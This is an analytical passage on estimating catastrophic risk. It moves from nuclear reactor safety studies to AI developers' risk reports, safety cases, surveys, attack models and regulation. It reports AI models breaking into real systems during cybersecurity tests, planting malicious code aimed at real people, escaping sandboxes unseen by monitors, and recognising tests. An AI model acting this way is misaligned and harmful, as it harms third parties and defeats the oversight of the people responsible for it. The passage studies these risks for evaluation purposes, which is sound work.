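American reactors had accumulated roughly 5,000 reactor-years by the mid-2020s, about 4,500 of them after Three Mile Island, and no other U.S. commercial core had melted. Over the whole period, the Study's median estimate implies 0.25 expected melts, and its upper bound implies 1.25. The one melt that occurred is consistent with either figure.

The years since 1979 are more informative about the precursor estimate. If the revised rate of at least 1 in 770 per reactor-year had persisted, about six more accidents would have been expected in the country, and the chance of having none would have been about 0.3 percent. Either the estimate was too high, reactors became safer, or both. The record is not enough to tell which. It is also consistent with rates well above the Study's, because 4,500 reactor-years without a melt put the 95 percent upper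 limit at about 1 in 1,500.

Two severe accidents happened outside the United States. In April 1986, a power surge during a test destroyed Unit 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor used graphite to sustain its chain reaction, became unstable at low power and lacked a full American-style containment. In March 2011, an earthquake cut Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and a tsunami then flooded its emergency generators and electrical equipment. The cores of three boiling water reactors melted.

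Fukushima is the more relevant case for the Study. The three reactors had the same general type of containment as Peach Bottom and lost cooling in a station blackout, the type of accident that NUREG-1150 had ranked first for Peach Bottom. Risk analysts had therefore foreseen the sequence, but the plant's owner and regulators had underestimated the likelihood of a tsunami there large enough to cause it. A common cause from outside the plant disabled several safeguards at several reactors. The Review Group had doubted the Study's conclusion that earthquakes contributed little to the risk.

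Reactors worldwide have accumulated somewhat more than 20,000 reactor-years. Using 20,000 as a round figure, the core-melt rate depends on what one counts.

| What one counts | Number | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Severely damaged cores in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 |
| The same cores, plus two at Saint-Laurent in France where a little fuel melted, in 1969 and 1980 | 7 | 1 in 2,900 |

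The Study's median implies one melted core in 20,000 reactor-years, and its upper bound implies five, the number in the second row. If the median were correct and the melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4 percent. But the three melts at Fukushima had the same cause. Counting them as one accident leaves three independent accidents in the record, and the chance of at least three under the median is 8 percent. The world record therefore fits the top of the Study's range better than the middle, but it does not rule out the middle.

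Even this comparison applies the Study far beyond the limits its team set, which were 100 reactors and about five years. The team had not analyzed a Soviet reactor or a site on the Japanese coast.

Worldwide accident rates pool reactors with different designs, regulators and periods of operation, so a rate that includes Chernobyl does not describe any plant in the United States. But separating the data leaves each group with one accident or none, and its rate is then uncertain by a factor of 50 or more. Leaving Chernobyl out also requires leaving out the accident-free years of similar reactors, so the rate falls by less than one might expect.

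Improvement over time is also hard to establish from core melts alone. The one commercial melt in the United States occurred in the first 9 percent of the country's commercial reactor-years. If the rate had never changed, the chance of a single melt falling that early would be 9 percent, which suggests improvement but is far from conclusive. The case for improvement depends more on plant modifications and the decline in serious precursors. These are good reasons to expect a lower rate, but estimating how much lower requires the same kind of model that was supposed to be checked against the accident record.

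### The method's return to regulation

Three Mile Island restored the method's standing at the NRC before anyone had settled these questions. Commissions that investigated the accident recommended greater use of risk assessment. By 1982, according to the NRC's history, the agency's chairman, Nunzio Palladino, considered the method important for licensing reviews, safety requirements, new designs and decisions about research and inspection. The agency's historian argues that the method benefited once people no longer relied on it to prove that reactors were safer than other technologies. Engineers could use it to find weaknesses, and uncertainty in the total risk mattered less for that purpose.

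Risk assessments helped justify starting backup feedwater pumps automatically, and they were part of the basis for the NRC's rules on failed scrams and station blackouts. By 1990 the agency required every plant owner to do some form of risk assessment. In 1995 the Commission directed its staff to use the method in all regulatory matters as far as the state of the art allowed.

Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, let owners use risk results to support changes to their plants' licenses, including relaxed requirements. In this approach, which the NRC calls "risk-informed," the calculated risk is one input alongside conventional engineering analysis, safety margins and multiple layers of protection, and the owner has to monitor the plant after the change. Under the guide, an increase in core-damage frequency of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year counts as very small. That threshold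 is a fiftieth of the Study's core-melt estimate and far smaller than the uncertainty in any plant's total. Errors shared by the calculations before and after the change cancel out, as in a ranking, but errors in modeling the change itself do not.

### The dispute over relaxed requirements

The argument of the 1970s revived when the NRC used risk results to relax requirements. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), the Union of Concerned Scientists called the assessments seriously flawed and accused the NRC of using them to increase the danger to the public. According to the report, the assessments assumed that plants always complied with safety requirements, had no design defects and did not deteriorate with age. The group wanted the NRC to stop reducing safety margins until plant owners had corrected the calculations.

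Its strongest evidence came from pairs of similar plants. Some events at the Callaway plant in Missouri appeared 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core than the same events at Wolf Creek in Kansas, which had the same standardized design. In Tennessee, the calculated chance of an accident at Watts Bar was originally about 13 times that at Sequoyah, but only twice as high after recalculation. The estimates for a third pair, at Indian Point in New York, differed by just over 25 percent, far less than the uncertainty in either one.

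In *Union of Concerned Scientists Report, "Nuclear Plant Risk Studies"*, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards rejected most of the Union's criticism. The committee replied that plants of the same design often differ in equipment and procedures, and that the results should reflect real differences in risk. It also disputed the significance of counting violations. A study of design problems had found that about 8 percent had some safety significance in 1990 and only about 1 percent in 1998. The committee denied that assessments ignored serious human mistakes, since risk assessment had first drawn attention to human error.

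The advisers were persuasive on several of these points, but they did not fully explain the recalculation at Watts Bar. Differences between plants can explain why two estimates disagree, but not why the ratio fell from 13 to 2 after analysts revised their work, unless the plants also changed in the meantime. The committee conceded that results depended partly on the team and its approach, and hoped that quality standards then being written would reduce this effect. It also acknowledged that some assessments were deficient, but doubted that the NRC would rely on them.

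The two sides largely agreed about public access to the assessments. The Union of Concerned Scientists had worked from outdated summaries because the current assessments were not public. The committee thought that people might not trust decisions based on calculations they could not see, and it asked the NRC to improve access. Twenty-two years earlier, the Review Group had complained that outsiders could not follow the Study, although they had the document.

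The NRC also began using risk assessments to grade safety violations. It assigns each finding a color, from green for the least serious through white and yellow to red for the most serious. Both this system and the 1998 guide were still in use in 2025. The grades give plant owners a reason to argue for lower risk estimates, and Lochbaum found that they did. For ten yellow and red findings since 2000, the industry's estimates averaged 12.7 percent of the NRC's. The closest industry estimate, for a 2005 violation at Palo Verde in Arizona, was half the NRC's.

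Excluding the automatic agreement on Three Mile Island, the industry's average rose considerably, from 2 percent of the NRC's figure for the older precursors to 12.7 percent for the yellow and red findings. Lochbaum concluded that the gap had hardly narrowed because he included Three Mile Island, which raised the older average to 11.8 percent. His selection also exaggerates the remaining gap. Findings are rated yellow or red when the NRC's estimate is high, so a second estimate of the same events will tend to be lower even if neither side is biased. Still, the industry's figure was below the NRC's in all ten cases, on average by a factor of about eight, which is larger than the factor of 5 that the Study allowed in 1975 for its entire core-melt estimate.

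## How estimates of catastrophic AI risk are made and published

The nuclear industry and its regulator used the same kind of calculation, though their estimates for the same event could differ by a factor of eight. AI developers have no common method. Some estimates of catastrophic AI risk are a single word from the company that built the system. Others are structured arguments for safety, probabilities given by individuals, or numerical models of how an accident or attack would unfold.

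### Anthropic's ratings in words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The latest, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covers models in use by July 15. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Much of the report concerns misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts in ways a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Anthropic lists eight pathways from misalignment to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research and a model copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

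Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary, sets out the core of the argument. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

P(misalignment) × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented.

Anthropic fills in most of these terms with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
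| Unknown, across many situations | Very unlikely | Not rated | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, only in particular situations | Not rated separately | Low | Likely |

The evidence comes from tests of the models, experience with earlier ones, monitoring of internal use, and experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave. Much of it depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities," the ability to evade the company's oversight on purpose. If they had such abilities, the absence of observed sabotage would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail, so a single mistake could make several terms in the table too low.

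Together, the claims imply a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated it "low," one step higher. In the system card published with a later model, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures." In those incidents, Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It is reasonable to raise a rating because of uncertainty, since a wider range around the same median has a higher mean, as with the core-melt estimate. But readers cannot tell from the word "low" whether Anthropic's best guess also moved, or how wide the range has become.

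The rating has changed slowly. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) began the series with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the models the company had deployed by that summer. Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, then noted an increase for Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 carried the August rating forward. In November the company kept it for Claude Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

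| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low |
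| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

Verbal expressions of probability have misled careful readers before. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, although they had all agreed to the same wording.

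Anthropic's August report lists among its limitations that covert capabilities might be stronger than the company believes and that dangerous behavior might appear suddenly as models grow. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as writing about Model 2, "we are less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports." Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

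Another difficulty is that the models often recognize tests. In 43 percent of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators using tools that read the model's internal activity found that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) credits the company with measuring how often this happens but objects that it gives little or no estimate of how much it changes the models' behavior. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results or even tell in which direction they are wrong.

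### Who has checked the ratings

Outsiders have depended on Anthropic for access. The company removes text from the public reports that could help with misuse or reveal commercial secrets, while an internal team sees the full version. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.

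METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has nevertheless published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. A reviewer who has only the report can check whether the argument follows from the evidence described, but not whether the description is accurate.

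METR received much more non-public data for its review of the section on automated research, and this access affected its conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although Anthropic had concluded that they had not.

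Reviewers have also compared companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger from AI agents working inside the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Such a grade measures how thoroughly a company looks for danger, not how much danger there is.

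### OpenAI and the move toward safety cases

OpenAI's best-known ratings describe what a model can do. In September 2026 it placed Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can, with suitable tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a capability is easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards are in place and how well the targets defend themselves.

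OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes those safeguards at each stage of a model's life. During research, OpenAI confines models to isolated environments, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. When staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors it closely, and for public release it adds protection against misuse. The company also requires a review before a model moves to the next stage, and it has begun using safety cases.

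A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. The developer starts with a top claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could use: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it would behave well even if it could cause harm, or credible AI advisers have judged it safe. As models become more capable, the developer can no longer argue that they are incapable of catastrophe and has to rely on the other arguments.

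A safety case need not contain a probability, but its structure has consequences for one. Suppose a case needs eight claims to be true, and the developer is 95 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all eight hold is

0.95^8 = 0.66.

If the claims are not independent, the chance that all of them are true can be anywhere from 60 to 95 percent. Every claim can therefore be strongly supported while the conclusion is still fairly weak, and a reader who sees only the word "likely" beside each claim may not notice this.

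OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, on their most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. It acknowledges uncertainty more openly than most safety documents do, but only about the quality of the method, and it gives no range for the risk.

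OpenAI has also started letting outsiders check its work from inside the company. Under *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce are to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the right to publish. Embedded assessment matters because a safety case contains its own list of what needs to be proved, and an assessor who can question staff has a better chance of finding what is missing from that list.

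### Personal probabilities and surveys

Some of the highest published figures come from people who work on these same models. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and was an internal reviewer of the 2025 pilot report. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported that he put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. He also judged current models to be low-risk.

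These views are compatible because they concern different things. The company's rating covers its present models, including any damage they might do to later ones. Hubinger's figure covers every model that anyone might build in ten years, most of which do not exist yet. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 in the first year. If it stayed there, the total over ten years would be about 1 percent. If it grew by half each year, the total would be

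1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0015)(1 − 0.00225)... = 0.11,

and more than half of that would fall in the last three years. A low rating today is thus weak evidence against a high figure for the decade. It would become stronger evidence if ratings stayed low, for good reasons, while capabilities rose.

Individuals who estimate the risk usually publish no calculation, and nobody can score a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. Surveys at least show how much informed people disagree. In late 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5 percent. The mean was 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Another group,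 asked about the same outcome caused specifically by humans failing to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The narrower event cannot be more probable than the broader one, so the higher figure must come from the wording or from chance differences between the groups.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 found a wider gap. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, paid specialists and "superforecasters," people with excellent records on short-term questions, to argue with each other over several months. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

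Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) then selected people from the two ends of the debate for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. After weeks of discussion, the worried group still put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent, a ratio of more than 160 to 1. The researchers looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might bring the two estimates closer, but found that even the best would close only a small part of the gap.

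That gap is larger than it would be in a random sample because the participants were selected for disagreement. Specialists may also worry more because people who worry choose the field, while superforecasters earned their records on events unlike an AI catastrophe. All these answers predate the models of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say now.

### Numerical models of accidents and attacks

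The AI risk estimates most similar to the Reactor Safety Study divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) propose a general version of this method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors work through a list of a model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They assign each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, record their evidence and assumptions, and combine the results in a report card. The bands allow for uncertainty, and outsiders can use the records to dispute particular steps.

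Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) modeled a narrower danger in more detail in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models, each for a different kind of attack. Analysts choose an attacker, a target and a method, and divide the attack into stages using ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques. They estimate how often such attacks happen and succeed without AI, and how much damage they do. Experts then judge how those estimates would change if attackers had an AI model with a given score on a cybersecurity benchmark, a standard set of test problems. A computer then samples many times from the estimated ranges, as the Study's computer did.

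The output is a distribution of expected harm with and without AI. The next table shows the arithmetic for one type of attack, using invented numbers.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active criminal groups | 20 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then spreading through it | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 50% | 50% |
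| Chance of then causing the damage | 40% | 40% |
| Successful attacks per year | 4 | 16.2 |
| Expected damage at $1 million each | $4 million | $16.2 million |

No input rises by more than half, but the expected damage quadruples. Such a model can also show where a defense would help most. If better monitoring halved the chance of avoiding detection, it would halve the expected damage.

The range around the total depends on how the errors combine. Suppose the number of groups, the attempts per group and the overall chance of success each have an error factor of 3, and the damage per attack has an error factor of 5. If the errors are independent, the product has an error factor of about 12, which gives a range of $1.3 million to $196 million. If one mistaken belief pushes all four in the same direction, the error factor is 3 × 3 × 3 × 5, or 135. The fourfold increase is probably more reliable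 than either total because errors shared by both totals largely cancel, as they do in a ranking.

Much of the input is still opinion. Barrett, Murray and colleagues used a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see each other's and revise their own. They also had language models play the part of experts, which makes it practical to fill in hundreds of values but adds no new observations of attacks. Inferring a criminal's success rate from a benchmark score is probably the weakest step. It becomes weaker still when models approach a perfect score, because a much more capable model can then score only slightly higher than a capable one.

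Unlike a rating in words, these models let another analyst replace a single input, rerun the calculation and see whether the answer changes. But they cover only the attacks someone thought to include, and they suit misuse better than misalignment. Analysts can draw on decades of crime records, but they have no base rate for catastrophic sabotage by an AI system because none has yet occurred.

### What governments ask for

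The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Signatories to its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that companies can use to show compliance, agree to estimate both for each "systemic" risk from their most advanced models. The estimate can be a range of percentages paired with a range of damage in euros, but it does not have to include a number. It can also be a score such as "moderate" or a grid that pairs a likelihood with an impact.

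The code is stricter about the limits against which companies judge their estimates. Companies must define measurable tiers of risk in advance, based at least on capabilities, and explain why a model in a given tier is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for the uncertainty of their evidence. They also report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

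California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition quantifies severity but sets no minimum probability for a risk to count as "material." Large developers must publish summaries of their assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies one process to the European and Californian requirements. It covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used only inside the company that might circumvent oversight.

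Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement carries out a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the auditors, so the companies will have to choose auditors before the standards for the audits are settled. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure for estimating risk without confirming the estimate itself.

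### Whether to set numerical limits

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for limits stated as a probability and a severity, such as a maximum yearly chance of an accident that kills a given number of people. Such limits directly address what society cares about. They would let regulators treat different dangers consistently and make it harder for a company to decide after a test that the result was acceptable.

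Recent experience gives that argument some support. In a single August report, Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and judged its models against them. Mowshowitz thought the new wording on research was fine but worried that the biological threshold now covered too few routes to a weapon. In his review of Mythos 5.2, he complained that readers could not tell what result would have crossed that threshold. Graders had estimated that reproducing participants' work in one biology exercise without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No submission had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Both figures describe what the model added, but neither was published with a limit for comparison.

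People can still disagree about whether a numerical limit has been reached. Anthropic's limit for automated research is a sustained doubling in the pace of development caused by AI, and its internal measures did not show one in September. Mowshowitz reports that METR later estimated the acceleration inside the company at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That range includes the limit of 2, and Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The numerical limit did make the disagreement precise in a way that the word "low" could not have.

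The main argument against limits on probability is that nobody can measure the probability. Experience can't show that it is low enough. Ruling out a chance of catastrophe above 1 percent per model, at 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 comparable models without a catastrophe, but developers replace their models every few months, and each replacement is meant to differ from the last. Expert judgment can't make up for this lack of data if informed people's estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more. A strict numerical limit would also reward companies for finding assumptions that bring the estimate just under it.

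Near misses may eventually provide better data, as they did for reactors. In October 2026 Anthropic published examples of its models exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around access restrictions, all with minimal effects. To turn such events into a rate, analysts would need to know how many tasks the models had performed, how many similar events had gone unnoticed, and how likely each event was to lead to something much worse. The last is the hardest to estimate, because developers and their critics have not agreed on an event tree for an AI catastrophe.

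Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise for now. Companies would state the level of risk they consider acceptable and use it to work out which capabilities require which safeguards. They would then base their decisions mainly on capabilities, which they can test more reliably than they can estimate risk. The probability would still affect every decision through the choice of capability thresholds, and an outsider could ask how the company had derived those thresholds from it.

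## Judging an AI risk estimate offered as evidence of safety

When a developer publishes a risk estimate to justify releasing a model or continuing to train one, readers have to decide whether the estimate is good enough for that purpose. The Review Group had to make the same kind of judgment about WASH-1400, a much longer document. The group's main criticisms can be restated as seven questions, which apply equally to a percentage, a safety case or a single word such as "low."

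| Question | A good answer | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Which pathways to catastrophe does the estimate cover, and what is missing? | A list, reasons for each omission, and a search for gaps by people who did not write the list | A claim of completeness that rests only on the authors' confidence |
| Which inputs are data and which are judgment? | A label and a source for every input | Test scores that become real-world probabilities without explanation |
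| What could defeat all the safeguards together? | Named shared causes, with evidence about how likely each one is | Failure rates multiplied together with no evidence of independence |
| How wide is the range, and why? | A range that follows from stated doubts, including doubt about the argument itself | A single figure, or a narrow range that nobody can explain |
| Can an outsider repeat the calculation? | An outsider with full access has done so and published the result | Key steps that readers must take on trust |
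| Does the summary match the body? | A summary that gives the range, the worst outcomes and the main limitations | Reassuring comparisons up front and caveats in the back |
| What decision can the number support? | A stated use, with evidence strong enough for that use | An estimate made for one purpose that reappears as proof of safety |

### Pathways and inputs

No list of possible accidents is complete. Lewis and colleagues explained that tracing every connection in a real reactor would produce billions of chains of events, so analysts have to study a small selection. The reviewers therefore wanted analysts only to show, with reasonable assurance, that the chains they left out contributed little to the risk.

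That standard is harder to meet for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found no objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. It suggests that many current methods may effectively give only a lower bound on the risk. Omitting a pathway to harm can only make an estimate too low, unlike a mistaken input, which can push it up or down.

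Anthropic's August risk report addresses this issue with an explicit claim, "Threat modeling is sufficient," which is one of eight numbered claims in its argument about misalignment. Stating the claim is good practice because critics can then attack it directly, for example by describing a pathway missing from the eight the company lists. The claim still needs support from people who did not help draw up that list.

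Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs to AI risk models into experiments, records of past incidents and expert judgments. Benchmarks can show that a capability exists, but they are poor evidence of how often anyone will use it or how much harm would follow. Incident records often omit whether the attackers used AI. Few experts know both current AI and a field such as biological weapons, and even they struggle to give useful estimates without data. Jackson and colleagues warn that using language models in place of experts is circular, because the models would be estimating the risk of the same kind of system as themselves.

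A measured input can also mislead if it measures something other than what the estimate needs. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of whether models could break out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the tests, reports that in the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, 45 percent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

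The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, and these made up 64 percent of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16 percent of runs there. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its written reasoning, and the model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. An analyst could truthfully label the 45 percent as data, but it does not measure the chance that the released model would escape from a company's own sandbox.

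### Causes that defeat several safeguards together

AI companies increasingly accept that no single safeguard is reliable enough, so they combine several in the hope that one will work where another fails. Nuclear engineers call this defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows that the benefit depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail for different reasons. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion attempts. If they always fail together, they fail once in 10 attempts, the same as a single safeguard.

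Dung and Mai then compared seven alignment techniques, methods of making a model behave as intended, against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in capabilities and developers' unwillingness to accept the cost or loss of performance that a technique requires. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share failure conditions, although the overlap varies. The analysis is theoretical, so readers can use it to decide where to look for shared causes but not to estimate how often they occur.

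Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Everyone involved had assumed that the test environment was not connected to the internet. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

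Several protections depended on that one assumption. The environment was supposed to keep the models away from real targets. Anthropic had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests and seems harmless if the models can't reach a real target. The models' own judgment could have been a third barrier, but their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Because the assumption was false, all three protections were weaker at once, and anyone who had multiplied their separate failure rates would have badly underestimated the danger.

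Detection had a similar problem. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which it chose because it believed the models in them could have reached the internet. It missed another set of transcripts in which models had also been connected. That set contained the fourth incident, which happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

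The false assumption is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate AISI test, where the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, it tried to attack real people by planting malicious code in software they might install. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated that test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Correcting a false belief about the test environment would not have been enough to make the model safe.

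### An invented example: three safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented and describe no real system. A company relies on a sandbox, an automated monitor and the model's training to refuse harmful tasks. Each fails in 1 percent of dangerous attempts, and harm follows only if all three fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000.

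Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, such as a false belief that the system is offline. That cause occurs in 0.1 percent of attempts, and each safeguard fails for its own reasons in the other 0.9 percent. The chance that all three fail is about

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0010007,

or 1 in 1,000. Each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before, but the combined risk is 1,000 times higher.

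The company's argument might also be wrong in a way that neither calculation covers. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The probability a reader needs is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. In the example, X is a dangerous attempt that gets past all the safeguards. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the argument is unsound, and that in this case 10 percent of dangerous attempts succeed. With the shared cause included, the formula gives

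P(X) = 0.0010007 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595,

or about 1 in 170. The table separates the two parts of the sum.

| Assumptions | Successes per million attempts if the argument is sound, weighted by that chance | Successes per million from an unsound argument | Total per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, argument certainly sound | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared cause, argument certainly sound | 1,001 | 0 | 1,001 |
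| Independent failures, 5% chance the argument is unsound | 1 | 5,000 | 5,001 |
| Shared cause, 5% chance the argument is unsound | 951 | 5,000 | 5,951 |

In the last row, 84 percent of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. Halving that probability, from 5 to 2.5 percent, would cut the total risk by 42 percent, while removing the shared cause would cut it by 16 percent. Eliminating every failure that affects only one safeguard at a time would prevent less than one success per million attempts, although the original figure of 1 percent describes failures of that kind.

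The example also supports Dung and Mai's advice to favor safeguards that fail for different reasons, even if they fail more often. Suppose the company adds a crude fourth safeguard that fails one time in five, but for unrelated reasons, and still works if the main argument is wrong. The total falls by a factor of five to about 1,190 per million. A fourth safeguard that fails only 1 percent of the time but depends on the same assumptions as the others would barely change the total.

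Other inputs would give a different answer. Ord and colleagues describe a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The result is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. With those values in the three-safeguard example, an unsound argument would add only one success per million, and the shared cause would be the largest term. A reviewer needs to compare the terms in each case because no one term is always the largest.

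### How much doubt the range should include

The hardest number to estimate in such a calculation is usually P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to give it. The chance of a flaw is somewhat easier to estimate because other fields have records of their mistakes. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Another study found errors in about 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes that would rarely have mattered.

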